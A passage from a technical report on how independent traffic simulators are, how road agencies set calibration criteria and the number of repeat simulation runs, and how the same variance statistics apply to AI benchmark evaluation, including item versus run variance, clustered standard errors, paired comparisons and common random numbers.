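The group found MATSim's stronger reaction surprising because both models use the same choice formula, and suggested that people in MATSim may become more sensitive to price as they revise their plans. Longer rides in MATSim may also explain part of the difference, because an extra €0.50 per kilometre added €4.15 to the average ride there and only €2.35 in the other model. Per extra euro, the number of rides fell by about 10% in MATSim and 8% in the other model, a much smaller gap. The models seem to differ mainly in which trips people would make with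 the service, and less in how much passengers dislike paying.

Neither model had been calibrated, meaning adjusted until its output matched observed data. Calibration would probably bring the two models' ride counts and ride distances closer together. The models could still respond differently to a new fare, because two models can match today's traffic for different reasons.

### How independent the simulators are

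Agreement between two simulators is stronger evidence when they have less in common, and CityFlow and SUMO share a lot. Their default car-following rules both come from a model that Stefan Krauß published in 1998, and Chen's group copied SUMO's versions of several rules into CityFlow. The road networks began as SUMO files and were translated by a converter that CityFlow's developers wrote. Those developers had also checked CityFlow's travel times against SUMO's when they introduced the simulator, so some agreement was a design goal.

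The other comparisons also shared a good deal. The Chattanooga network for Vissim and Aimsun came from an existing SUMO file, so all three simulators would have inherited a missing lane in that file. In Hamburg, mobiTopp produced the residents' plans for both models, and both used the same survey to predict choices. If the people surveyed overstated their interest in shared rides, both forecasts would be too high. (Two AI harnesses that use the same grader have a similar weakness.)

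A short calculation shows why comparing the simulators cannot reveal an error they share. Let $\theta$ be the true value on the road, $c$ the error common to both simulators, and $a$ and $b$ the errors peculiar to each. With enough runs to average out the seeds, the difference between their results is

$$(\theta + c + a) - (\theta + c + b) = a - b$$

The common error $c$ cancels. It could be one minute or one hour, and the two simulators would agree equally well.

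Sharing inputs still makes it easier to explain why two simulators disagree. If two teams each draw their own network and estimate their own demand, and their results differ, they will struggle to tell whether the software or the inputs caused the difference. But agreement is weaker evidence when the inputs are shared. Teams should therefore share as much as possible when they want to find out how two simulators differ, but a team that wants to confirm a forecast should share as few inputs as is practical.

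Building a scenario separately for each simulator takes a lot of work, which pushes most researchers towards sharing inputs. Xu, Saroj and colleagues (2020), in *Developing An Automated Microscopic Traffic Simulation Scenario Generation Tool*, say that other teams find it hard to reproduce a scenario in a different simulator, which weakens the conclusions drawn from it. Their tool, RealTwin, generates the same scenario for SUMO, Vissim and Aimsun from a single set of inputs. This makes comparisons much easier, but it also copies any wrong assumption into all three. If the user has no turning counts for an approach where drivers can go straight, left or right, RealTwin assumes that 80% go straight and 10% turn each way. If half the drivers actually turn left, the three simulators could produce closely matching results that are all wrong.

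Two simulators can load the same file and still end up with different road networks. When Saroj's group imported the Chattanooga roads into Vissim, some links overlapped and others were left unconnected. If an analyst misses such an error, it could make traffic back up in one simulator, and the result would look like a difference in how the simulators model driving.

### Agreement with the road

The Hamburg comparison includes one figure from real traffic, the average direct distance of a trip with MOIA, the city's ride-pooling service, which was between 6 and 7 kilometres. One model gave 4.7 and the other 8.3, both outside that range. Their average, 6.5, falls within it only because one model happened to be too low and the other too high. The models could also have agreed on a wrong figure, for example if both had given 8.3.

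Researchers can also test a simulator directly against recorded traffic. Unlike a comparison between simulators, this can show that a simulator is unrealistic even if all the others produce similar results. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) used recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars. Given one second of real traffic, SUMO generated 32 versions of the next eight seconds. It received an overall realism score of 0.653, based on how these versions compared with what the vehicles actually did, including how they moved, how they interacted and whether they kept to the road.

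The test is narrow, however, because eight seconds is long enough to judge how a driver brakes but not whether a queue will block the previous junction an hour later. The recordings were also incomplete. A car's sensors capture only the traffic lights facing its own approach, so Liang had to estimate the others.

Many planning questions concern a toll or lane that does not exist yet, so there are no real data to compare the simulation with. Chen and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which engineers use simulators because detailed real data are hard to collect, but need such data to check the simulators. A second simulator is often the only other practical check, and it can expose errors that the two programs do not share.

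## What road agencies require

Road agencies ask engineers to repeat runs with different seeds. They generally check whether a model is wrong by comparing its output with observed traffic, not with a second simulator. The most detailed procedure is in the 2019 guidelines that Wunderlich and colleagues wrote for the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). State transport departments decide how much of these recommendations to adopt.

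### Kinds of day come before seeds

Wunderlich and colleagues call demand, incidents and weather first-order sources of variation because they contribute most to day-to-day differences in congestion. They call the random behaviour of individual drivers second order. The analyst therefore has to deal with the differences between days before making repeat runs.

To do this, the analyst collects data for many days and uses a clustering algorithm to group days with similar demand, weather, incidents and congestion into "travel conditions". The guidelines' case study of Seattle's I-405 corridor has six, including days of low visibility and days with many incidents. For each condition, the analyst picks the real day closest to the group's average and builds a version of the model for that day. An average day would be a poor target because averaging a morning with a major crash and a morning without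 one produces a medium-sized crash that occurred on neither day.

The ranking fits the traffic counts and Vissim runs described earlier, in which volumes varied more than twice as much between real weekdays as between seeds. Variation between seeds can still be substantial, even if it is second order. In Alligator City, the invented town in the guidelines' worked examples, the peak commute time has a standard deviation of 2.2 minutes across 12 similar mornings and 1.46 minutes across four seeds.

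### Matching an observed day

The analyst then calibrates each version of the model, adjusting driver behaviour and demand until the simulated traffic resembles the chosen day. The 2019 guidelines replaced older advice to calibrate "to the analyst's satisfaction" with four criteria, which the analyst applies to each key measure, such as travel time in 15-minute intervals:

- At least 95% of the simulated values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the chosen day's values. The standard deviation here is the one between real days in the group.
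- At least two-thirds lie within one standard deviation, including the values at two critical times, such as the two worst peaks in travel time.
- The average size of the error is no larger than the average difference between the other days and the chosen day.
- The average error, with positive and negative errors cancelling, is no more than a third of that difference.

In the Alligator City example, the simulated commute passes the first three tests and fails the last. Its errors average 1.1 minutes in size, well below the limit of 1.84. But almost all the errors are in the same direction, so the simulated trips are 1.0 minute too long on average, above the limit of 0.61.

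Most states still use simpler targets. According to the National Academies review of guidance from 21 states, a typical rule is that modelled travel times on 85% of routes must be within 15% or one minute of the observed time, whichever is larger. A fixed percentage is easier to apply, but it doesn't account for how much real travel times vary from day to day.

Wunderlich and colleagues calibrate with a single seed because, they argue, seeds matter much less than travel conditions. This is a weak point in the procedure, because a model could pass with one seed and fail with another. The commute's standard deviation between seeds is 1.46 minutes, more than twice the 0.61-minute limit on the average error. That limit applies to an average over 17 intervals, so some of the noise will cancel, but a queue that happens to form early lengthens trips in many intervals at once. Transport for London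 (TfL) avoids this problem by requiring 20 seeds for calibrating and validating its Vissim models, according to a published summary of version 4.0 of the *TfL Traffic Modelling Guidelines*.

### From four runs to nine

Repeat runs enter the federal procedure when the analyst compares road schemes. The number of runs comes from a short calculation:

1. Run the model four times with different seeds for each scheme and travel condition. Calculate the mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$ of each key measure.
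2. Set the tolerance $e$, the acceptable error as a share of the mean. It comes from the field data: the analyst works out how precisely the observed days fix the real average at the two critical times, and takes the larger margin of error. If that is below 5%, use 5%.
3. Calculate the number of runs, rounding up:

$$N = \left(\frac{t\,s}{e\,\bar{x}}\right)^2$$

4. Repeat this for every key measure and travel condition, and use the largest $N$ for all of them.

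Here $t$ is 3.182, the value of Student's t for four runs and 95% confidence. After $N$ runs, the margin of error around the mean is about $t\,s/\sqrt{N}$. Setting this equal to $e\,\bar{x}$ and solving for $N$ gives the formula.

Four runs of the Alligator City model gave a mean travel time of 32.7 minutes and a standard deviation of 1.46. With a 5% tolerance,

$$N = \left(\frac{3.182 \times 1.46}{0.05 \times 32.7}\right)^2 = 8.07$$

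so the analyst needs nine runs, five more than the first four.

The guidelines give a tolerance of 0.97% from the field data, which would have required 215 runs without the 5% floor. The 0.97% figure seems to be a mistake, since the 12 mornings in the guidelines' own table give a little over 4%, which is still below the floor. Wunderlich and colleagues added the floor because uncongested roads vary so little from day to day that the formula would otherwise require a huge number of nearly identical runs.

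The formula can also give a higher number of runs than necessary, because it keeps $t$ at 3.182 although $t$ falls as the number of runs grows. With the right $t$ for each possible number of runs, six are enough in this example. The three extra runs are a reasonable precaution, because four runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If travel times are normally distributed, a sample standard deviation of 1.46 minutes is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.8 to 5.4 minutes.

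The most common formulas for the number of runs assume a normal distribution. *What Statistics Suggest about Required Runs for Simulating Signalized Intersection Delays* analysed 55 intersections in three Missouri models, found that average delay does not always follow that distribution, and concluded that the formulas' assumption is invalid.

### The 2004 table

The earlier federal method, in FHWA's *Appendix B* (2004), left the precision to the analyst, who chose how wide the confidence interval could be. Its full width is

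$$CI = \frac{2\,t\,s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Because $t$ depends on $N$, the analyst has to try different values of $N$ until the interval is narrow enough. FHWA printed a table to save people the trouble, but its figures do not match the formula. For an interval two standard deviations wide at 95% confidence, the table gives eight runs. Six runs give a width of 2.10 standard deviations and seven give 1.85, so seven are enough. The other entries for 95% are also too high:

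| Full width of interval, in standard deviations | Runs in the printed table | Runs from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83 | 64 |
| 1.0 | 23 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 10 |
| 2.0 | 8 | 7 |

The printed figures are consistent with a calculation that halves the 5% error probability twice, leaving 1.25% in each tail of the distribution instead of 2.5%. This mistake led anyone who followed the table to make more runs than necessary.

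In the 2004 version, the analyst also recalculates the standard deviation after finishing all the runs and checks whether there were enough of them. This second check, which the 2019 procedure lacks, would reveal whether the first four runs happened to be unusually alike.

### Testing whether two schemes differ

With the runs complete, the analyst tests whether the gap between two schemes is larger than random variation would explain. For each scheme, Wunderlich and colleagues average the results over the travel conditions, weighting each condition by its number of days. They then calculate

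$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_p^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of runs and $s_p^2$ is the pooled variance, which is the average of the two schemes' variances when both have the same number of runs.

Alligator City has to choose between a scheme called Adapt and Redirect and another called Better Bridge and Tunnel. The example compares their planning time index, the 95th-percentile travel time divided by the travel time on an empty road. The first scheme scores 1.85 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the second 2.65 with a standard deviation of 0.36. Nine runs of each give a pooled variance of 0.096 and a $t$ of −5.48. To conclude that the first scheme's index is lower, the analyst needs a $t$ below −1.746, so the result is clear. (The accompanying table mentions five seeds rather than nine. With five, $t$ would be −4.1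 and the conclusion would be the same.)

The guidelines print the threshold without its minus sign, as 1.746. The omission doesn't affect the result when $t$ is −5.48, but it could mislead someone who applied the rule to a closer comparison. Average travel time is 16.6 minutes with Adapt and Redirect and 16.4 with Better Bridge and Tunnel, which gives a $t$ of 0.6. Since 0.6 is less than 1.746, an analyst following the printed rule would conclude that Adapt and Redirect is faster, although its average time is longer. The runs actually show no clear difference in travel time. They also show no clear difference in the number of vehicles getting through, although Wunderlich and colleagues describe Adapt and Redirect as worse on that measure. It averages 138 fewer vehicles an hour, but with nine runs of each scheme the difference is only 0.8 standard errors.

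A more serious problem is that the guidelines' variance formula measures the spread between travel conditions, such as clear days and days with many incidents, while $n$ counts runs with different seeds. Adding seeds would therefore make the result look more certain without adding evidence about other kinds of day. To check whether the seeds could explain a difference, an analyst should use the variance between seeds within each condition.

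### Fixed minimums elsewhere

Other agencies set a minimum number of runs, with or without a formula. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Number of Simulation Runs* combines the federal formula with a general minimum of ten runs. Utah's guidance page *Calibration & Validation* also recommends at least ten. In England, Warwickshire County Council's *WCC Modelling Protocol Advice Note 003* (2023) rules out fewer than ten "in any circumstance".

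| | Fewest runs | Further rule |
|---|---|---|
| US federal guidelines, 2019 | 4, then the formula | If the formula gives more than 20, look for a fault |
| Texas | Usually 10 | No more than 25 per project |
| Utah | 10 | Add runs after excluding outliers |
| London | 20, for calibrating and validating Vissim models | TfL audits the model in stages |
| Warwickshire | 10 for each time period | Use at least 20 to judge how often the model locks up |

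The popularity of ten runs is weak evidence that ten is the right number. *Traffic Simulation* (Antoniou, Barcelo and colleagues, 2014) reviewed guidelines from eight countries and found that analysts usually make between five and ten runs, choosing the number arbitrarily or with a simple formula. Agencies also copy from one another, sometimes word for word. The US guidelines for microsimulation include a British accuracy target for large planning models, and apparently no one asked whether it suited much smaller networks.

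That target uses the GEH statistic, which measures the gap between two traffic volumes $M$ and $C$:

$$\text{GEH} = \sqrt{\frac{2(M-C)^2}{M+C}}$$

Utah also uses the GEH to decide whether an analyst needs more runs. $M$ is the traffic that gets through the simulated network, $C$ is the traffic that needs to get through, and a value above 5 means that more runs are required. If 5,000 vehicles need to get through and 4,600 do, the GEH is 5.8. More runs would help if one unusual jam had lowered the average. If the model has too little capacity, however, they will only give a more precise estimate of the same shortfall.

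### When the formula gives more than 20

When $N$ is large, Wunderlich and colleagues advise analysts to stop and look for a fault rather than use more computing time. So much variation between seeds may come from a coding error, or from gridlock that could not happen on a real road, for instance when two simulated vehicles each wait for the other to change lanes.

With a 5% tolerance, $N$ passes 20 once the standard deviation exceeds about 7% of the mean. For the Alligator City commute, the standard deviation would have to exceed about 2.3 minutes, and it was 1.46. For vehicle-hours on the congested freeways in Ziems's Phoenix network, it was far above the 7% limit, and the network did contain errors. But four runs give such a rough estimate of the standard deviation that $N$ could also pass 20 by chance, leading an analyst to look for an error that does not exist.

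The guidelines bar the use of results from an unstable model. This rule is sensible if the analyst finds an error, but it is harder to apply when the instability is real. A road near capacity that jams on some simulated mornings may also jam on some real ones. If there is no error, discarding the jammed runs makes the road look better than it is. In the earlier example of a freeway that jams in one run out of ten, leaving out that run lowers the average trip from 24 minutes to 20.

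When results vary widely between runs, the Texas agency, TxDOT, has analysts check for runs that deviate strongly. If the formula still calls for a very high number of runs, TxDOT caps it at 25, which limits the work but gives up some precision. If the formula calls for 60 runs at a 5% tolerance, for example, 25 runs achieve only about 7.7%. Utah lets consultants exclude outliers as long as they make additional runs, but replacing a jammed run with an ordinary one leaves the jam out of the average.

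Warwickshire County Council measures the percentage of runs, out of at least 20, that finish without locking up. A model has locked up when vehicles keep entering the network but none leave. A success rate of 50% or less is unacceptable and calls for immediate investigation. Above 50% and up to 75%, the modeller must still look for the cause. Between 75% and 85%, the council may ask for a brief explanation. Above 85%, it expects only a check for coding errors.

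This is more informative than an average that leaves out the failures, but the council does not expect the final analysis to include the percentage if the model is stable enough. Two runs in 20 could therefore lock up without readers of the final analysis knowing. The council also reasons that if some runs finish, the problem is not bad enough to stop the network from functioning. But a network that functions in 18 runs out of 20 may still fail on about one working morning in ten.

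### Other people instead of other simulators

In the federal guidelines, neither the calibration chapter nor the chapter on comparing schemes includes a second simulator. The National Academies review describes accuracy targets, parameter ranges and checklists in state guidance, but no requirement to rebuild a model in another program. Agencies tend to standardise on one program. The states' documents differ mainly in which software each department requires or encourages, and 19 of the 21 include material for particular packages.

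A few rules come closer to testing the software. Many state checklists include a check that the results are consistent with related traffic models, although a related model may share the same demand forecast. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that an analyst who has ruled out every input error simulate a single road or intersection whose capacity is easy to calculate by hand. According to Antoniou and colleagues, Japan's guideline goes further and includes tests of whether a simulator reproduces known features of traffic, such as the shockwave that travels backwards through a line of braking cars. These tests can expose a fault in the program without anyone building the scenario twice.

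Agencies put more effort into having different people check the same model. Transport for London's *Model Auditing Process* (2023) has auditors examine a model of the existing road first and a model of the proposed scheme later, with separate standards for each software package. Scheme developers usually hire outside experts to do the modelling, so the auditors are checking work that TfL did not do. Warwickshire's council lets its main modelling contractor run the model but not interpret the results, because it considers that a conflict of interest.

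Wisconsin's transport department scores each model for complexity and uses the score to decide who reviews it. A model that scores up to 3 needs a review only by the project team, while one that scores above 11 goes to statewide offices with federal oversight. Independent consultants review some of the models in between. A reviewer can find a missing lane or an implausible driver setting, but is unlikely to notice an error in the simulator's code.

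### How far practitioners comply

Few states have made the 2019 procedure their main guide. In the National Academies survey of 49 US transport departments, only four named the 2019 version of the federal guidelines as the one they use most often for calibration. Six named the 2004 version, 19 used their own state's guidance, 15 decided project by project and five gave other answers. Some of the state guidance draws on the federal documents, so those documents influence more departments than the ten that named them.

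The work involved is one reason for the slow uptake. The 2019 method needs data from many days and can require many runs. For example, six travel conditions, two schemes and nine seeds make 108 runs. Colorado allows the 2004 method for smaller projects where conditions vary little. Kentucky's transport department considers the extra work unnecessary for many of its projects.

Most departments also don't routinely use an independent reviewer. Of the 47 that answered the National Academies question about it, eight always do and 13 usually do, while 15 rarely or never do. Only 20 of the 49 departments have a process for recording when a project deviates from the modelling guidance.

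Practitioners' own accounts suggest larger gaps. In a 2011 survey that Antoniou and colleagues report, 19% of those who used traffic simulation did no calibration at all. Of those who did calibrate, 55% used guidelines and the rest relied on personal experience, so only about 45% of the whole group calibrated with guidelines. Neither survey checked the files behind finished projects, so actual practice may differ from what people reported. Antoniou and colleagues attribute part of the problem to money, and urge agencies to budget enough for the work that their guidelines require.

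## Statistical theory: what repeat runs can and cannot reduce

The agencies' formulas for the number of runs account only for variation from the random seed. A benchmark score also depends on which items are in the test, and repeat runs do not reduce this item variance.

### Two parts of the variance

Suppose a benchmark has $N$ items and a model solves item $i$ with probability $p_i$. In one run, the item scores 1 if the model solves it and 0 otherwise, so the item's score has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. This variance is zero for an item that the model always solves or always fails, and is largest, at 0.25, for an item that it solves half the time. The run's score is the average of the item scores. If the item scores are independent, the variance of the run's score is the sum of the item variances divided by $N^2$.

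The choice of items adds the second part. If the makers drew the items at random from a large pool, the average $p_i$ would vary from one such benchmark to the next with variance $\text{Var}(p_i)/N$. Together:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{N}$$

Averaging $K$ runs divides the first term by $K$ and leaves the second unchanged. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied this textbook result, the law of total variance, to language models.

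For a single run, the two terms add up to about $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})/N$, where $\bar{p}$ is the average success probability. The first term contains $\bar{p}$ minus the average of $p_i^2$, and the second contains the average of $p_i^2$ minus $\bar{p}^2$, so the average of $p_i^2$ cancels. An evaluator can therefore calculate the total standard error from one run. With repeat runs, the evaluator can also see how much of it comes from each source.

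Take an agent that solves 34.4% of 500 tasks, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.5 percentage points, as one of the agents tested by Bjarnason and colleagues did. The total standard error of one run is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.344 \times 0.656}{500}} = 0.021$$

or 2.1 points. Its square is 4.51, of which the runs account for $1.5^2 = 2.25$, leaving 2.26 for the items. Each source contributes about half. With ten runs, the standard error is $\sqrt{2.25/10 + 2.26}$, or about 1.6 points.

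| Runs | Standard error for these 500 tasks | Standard error for tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.5 |

Success probabilities must differ a lot between tasks to produce this split. If every task had a 34.4% chance of success, the agent would solve only 0.5% of tasks all five times, but it actually solved 15.5% all five times.

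An even split may be fairly common. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that success probabilities on many benchmarks are close to a beta distribution with parameters $\bar{p}$ and $1-\bar{p}$. The variance of that distribution is $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})/2$, half the total. But two tests with the same score can split their variance differently. The US standards institute NIST, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about tables of data, the models were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. On questions about whether an argument is valid, they were less consistent on each question and varied less between questions, so repeat runs would help more there.

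Lowering the sampling temperature can make runs agree without making the score more precise. In an example from Miller, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Per question, the run variance is 1/6 and the item variance is 1/12. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so the run variance disappears but the item variance rises to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and the evaluator can no longer reduce it by averaging repeat runs. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang similarly found that item variance dominated at temperature 0.2 and run variance at 0.8, while the total stayed the same.

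### Measuring the split

The obvious way to measure run-to-run variance is to compare the overall scores of several runs, but this is imprecise. If scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 1.5 points from ten runs is compatible with a true value between about 1.0 and 2.7. Item-level results are much more informative. In Wang's example of 100 coin-flip questions and five runs, an estimate that uses the results on each question has a variance about 500 times smaller than one that uses only the five scores. (Coin flips are a favourable case. The gain is smaller for items that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.)

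Even two runs can be enough to estimate the run variance. They disagree on item $i$ with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so the estimate is the share of items on which they disagree, divided by $2N$. In the 500-task example, two runs should disagree on about 112 tasks. That number would typically vary by less than 10, which determines the standard deviation between runs to within roughly 8%. A traffic modeller who records only one average travel time per run cannot use this method.

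### These tasks or tasks of this kind

Item variance should be left out when the claim is only about the items in the benchmark. Wang's examples are a driving test with published questions and a set of important open problems, where the goal is to solve those particular problems. NIST calls performance on the benchmark's own items "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". After ten runs, the 95% interval for the example agent is 33.5 to 35.3% for these 500 tasks and 31.3 to 37.5% for tasks of this kind.

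Most people who read a coding score want to know how the agent would do on other code, so the wider interval is usually the right one. The choice of interval can change a ranking. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Even the wider interval assumes that the benchmark's questions are a random sample from a larger population, which is rarely true. Miller describes that population as hypothetical and unseen. If the benchmark's makers kept only tasks with clear instructions, for instance, the formula would not account for the difference between those tasks and ordinary, vaguer ones.

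### One network with many seeds, many items with one run

The usual traffic study runs one network with many seeds, while the usual AI evaluation runs many items without repeat runs. The traffic study therefore measures run variance well but gives no information about other networks. This is often reasonable, because the planner wants to know about one particular junction. But a model of one Tuesday is also a single item from the population of days, and the travel conditions in the US federal guidelines are a way to add more.

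An AI evaluation typically has hundreds of tasks and one run. That is enough to estimate the standard error of a single score, because the differences between task results reflect both the choice of tasks and run-to-run variation. Doing ten runs, as is common in transport modelling, would reduce the example's standard error only from 2.1 to 1.6 points and take ten times as many attempts. Using the same 5,000 attempts on 5,000 different tasks would reduce it to 0.7, if that many tasks existed.

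Counting ten runs as 5,000 independent results would give a standard error of 0.7 points, less than half the correct figure for tasks of this kind. Miller recommends instead averaging the runs for each item before calculating the standard error across items. The federal guidelines make a similar mistake when they divide the variance between travel conditions by the number of seeds.

### Items that belong together

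Items can also depend on one another. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will tend to fail several of them. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in cluster $c$ and $\bar{s}$ is the average score,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c \left(\sum_i \left(s_{i,c}-\bar{s}\right)\right)^2}$$

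For each cluster, the formula adds up the scores' deviations from the overall average, then squares the sum. When scores in a cluster tend to be above or below average together, the deviations accumulate instead of cancelling, and the standard error rises. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34, so the questions were as informative as about 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which asks the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth.

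A mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between clusters directly, can replace Miller's formula. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that the two agree when all clusters have the same internal correlation. If some passages have highly redundant questions and others don't, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance, while the simple mixed model only approximates it.

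### Pairing two models by item

When two models answer the same items, part of the item variance cancels in the difference between their scores. Let $p_{A,i}$ and $p_{B,i}$ be their success probabilities on item $i$, and $v_A$ and $v_B$ their average run variances per item. With $K$ runs of each,

$$\text{Var}(\bar{A}-\bar{B}) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\text{Var}(p_{A,i}-p_{B,i}) + \frac{v_A+v_B}{K}\right]$$

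The first term is small if both models tend to score poorly on the same items. In practice, the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item and calculates the standard error from how much these differences vary.

Suppose a second agent has the same score and variances as the one in the example, and the two agents' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is then:

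| | One run each | Ten runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each agent | 3.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Same tasks, paired | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Repeat runs help more in a paired comparison than they did for a single score, because pairing has already removed most of the item variance and most of what remains comes from the runs. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant with neither pairing nor averaging over runs, 8 points with only one of them, and 2 to 4 points with both. The gain was even larger for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, where the part of the paired standard error due to items on SWE-bench Verified was about a sixth of the part due to runs.

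Pairing can also show that an apparent advantage is uncertain. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared a five-agent system for answering questions about Korean policy reports with a simpler system. They generated answers three times for each of 100 questions. On a scale from 0 to 2, the five-agent system scored 0.060 higher in correctness, with a 95% interval from −0.080 to 0.200. It scored 0.226 higher in completeness on the answerable questions, with an interval that excluded zero.

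Miller also turns the variance formula into a way to plan an evaluation, comparable to the agencies' formula for seeds. To detect a true difference $\delta$ with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of success, the benchmark needs

$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left[\text{Var}(p_{A,i}-p_{B,i}) + \frac{v_A+v_B}{K}\right]$$

In an example with no run variance and a correlation of 0.5 between scores, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference requires 969 items. This number is too high because of an arithmetic error. If two scores each have variance 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5, their difference has variance 1/12, not 1/9, so 727 items are enough.

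### Small benchmarks and hierarchical models

Miller's confidence intervals extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. This relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies treating the average as approximately normal. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed how this approximation fails on small benchmarks. If a model solves 20 out of 20 items, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%.

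Less extreme scores are also affected. In simulations with 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the observed results, also did poorly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single score, and Bayesian ones for clustered or paired results. Their main simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian method because the true scores were drawn from the distribution it assumed. When they changed that distribution, the Bayesian method still generally did no worse than the usual one. The choice hardly matters for the 500-task agent. After one run, the usual interval is 30.2 to 38.6%, and the Wilson interval is 30.4 to 38.7%.

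Hierarchical models give each item its own difficulty and assume that the difficulties come from a common distribution, so results on all the items help to estimate each difficulty. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents such a framework for evaluations with nested groups of tasks and few results. NIST fitted related statistical models to the results of 22 language models and obtained narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did. The gain in precision depends on additional assumptions, which the evaluator has to check.

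Grouping matters for agents too. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper, found that ignoring the groups can make models appear to differ significantly when they do not. The groups are not always obvious in advance, so Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts by similarity of meaning before fitting the statistical model.

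### Common random numbers

Simulation runs can be paired by using common random numbers, as Zhou and colleagues did in their Rotterdam–The Hague model. Both scenarios get the same draws, so much of the luck cancels in their difference. Suppose a traveller has a 50% chance of choosing option A, 30% of B and 20% of C. A random number below 0.5 means A, one from 0.5 to 0.8 means B, and a higher one means C, so a draw of 0.663 gives B. A policy then raises the chance of A to 60% and lowers the others to 25% and 15%. B now covers 0.6 to 0.85, so the same draw still gives B, whereas a fresh draw could have changed the choice by luck.

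Using the same seed in both scenarios is not enough to keep the draws matched. Most simulations take all their random numbers from a single sequence. As soon as one scenario uses an extra number, every later number goes to a different decision. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, solved this problem for models of disease:

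1. Each type of decision, such as whether a person becomes infected, has its own sequence of random numbers.
2. At every time step, the program moves each sequence to a position that depends only on the step, however many numbers it used before.
3. Each simulated person has a fixed slot in the list of draws, so an extra person does not shift everyone else's numbers. A newborn's slot comes from a draw assigned to a parent.
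4. For events between two people, such as one infecting the other, the program combines their individual numbers.

Klein's group tested matched draws on a programme to prevent deaths from bleeding after childbirth. When the programme reached 10% of mothers, the method cut the number of runs needed for a given precision by a factor of 38. At 90%, the factor was only 3, because the programme itself affected many more mothers. In a model of HIV prevention, the factor fell from 24 after 5 years to 1.4 after 50.

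Language models can share random draws as well. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds a random number to the logarithm of each possible token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Both models receive the same random numbers, so if they assign the same probabilities, they choose the same token. Sharing the numbers cut the number of samples needed to compare two Llama models on computer science questions by 40%, and by up to 75% for very similar models. It gave essentially no gain for very different models.

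This method requires the models' token probabilities and, in its basic form, a shared vocabulary, which rules out many comparisons between different companies' models. It will probably also help less with long agent tasks, because once two agents have taken different actions, the same random number applies to unrelated decisions, as in a simulation that draws all its random numbers from one sequence.

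Pairing by item is therefore the nearest practical equivalent to common random numbers for most AI evaluations. It requires only the same items and the score on each one. But unlike common random numbers, it cancels differences in item difficulty rather than chance variation within runs, so an evaluator who pairs by item may still need repeat runs.

### What breaks the formulas

The variance formula does not require normally distributed results, but the usual 95% interval for the mean can still be misleading. In the earlier example of a road that jams in one run out of ten, nine trips take 20 minutes and one takes 60. The interval is 15 to 33 minutes, although no trip takes less than 20. If an analyst sees no jam in five runs, the interval shrinks to a single point, as it does for a model with a perfect score.

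Some measures, such as the F1 score, are not averages. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 were too narrow on small samples.

Faults that affect many items together are harder to deal with. If the serving software is overloaded during one run, tasks throughout the benchmark may time out, so their outcomes are no longer independent. Suppose such faults shift a whole run's score with a standard deviation of 2 points. The example's true standard deviation between runs would then be $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 2^2}$, or 2.5 points, while the item-level calculation would still give about 1.5. Comparing the item-level figure with the spread of the overall scores can reveal the problem if there are enough runs and they do not all happen during the same overload. Wang notes that the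 item-level formula also fails for training seeds, because retraining a model changes its answers to many items at once.

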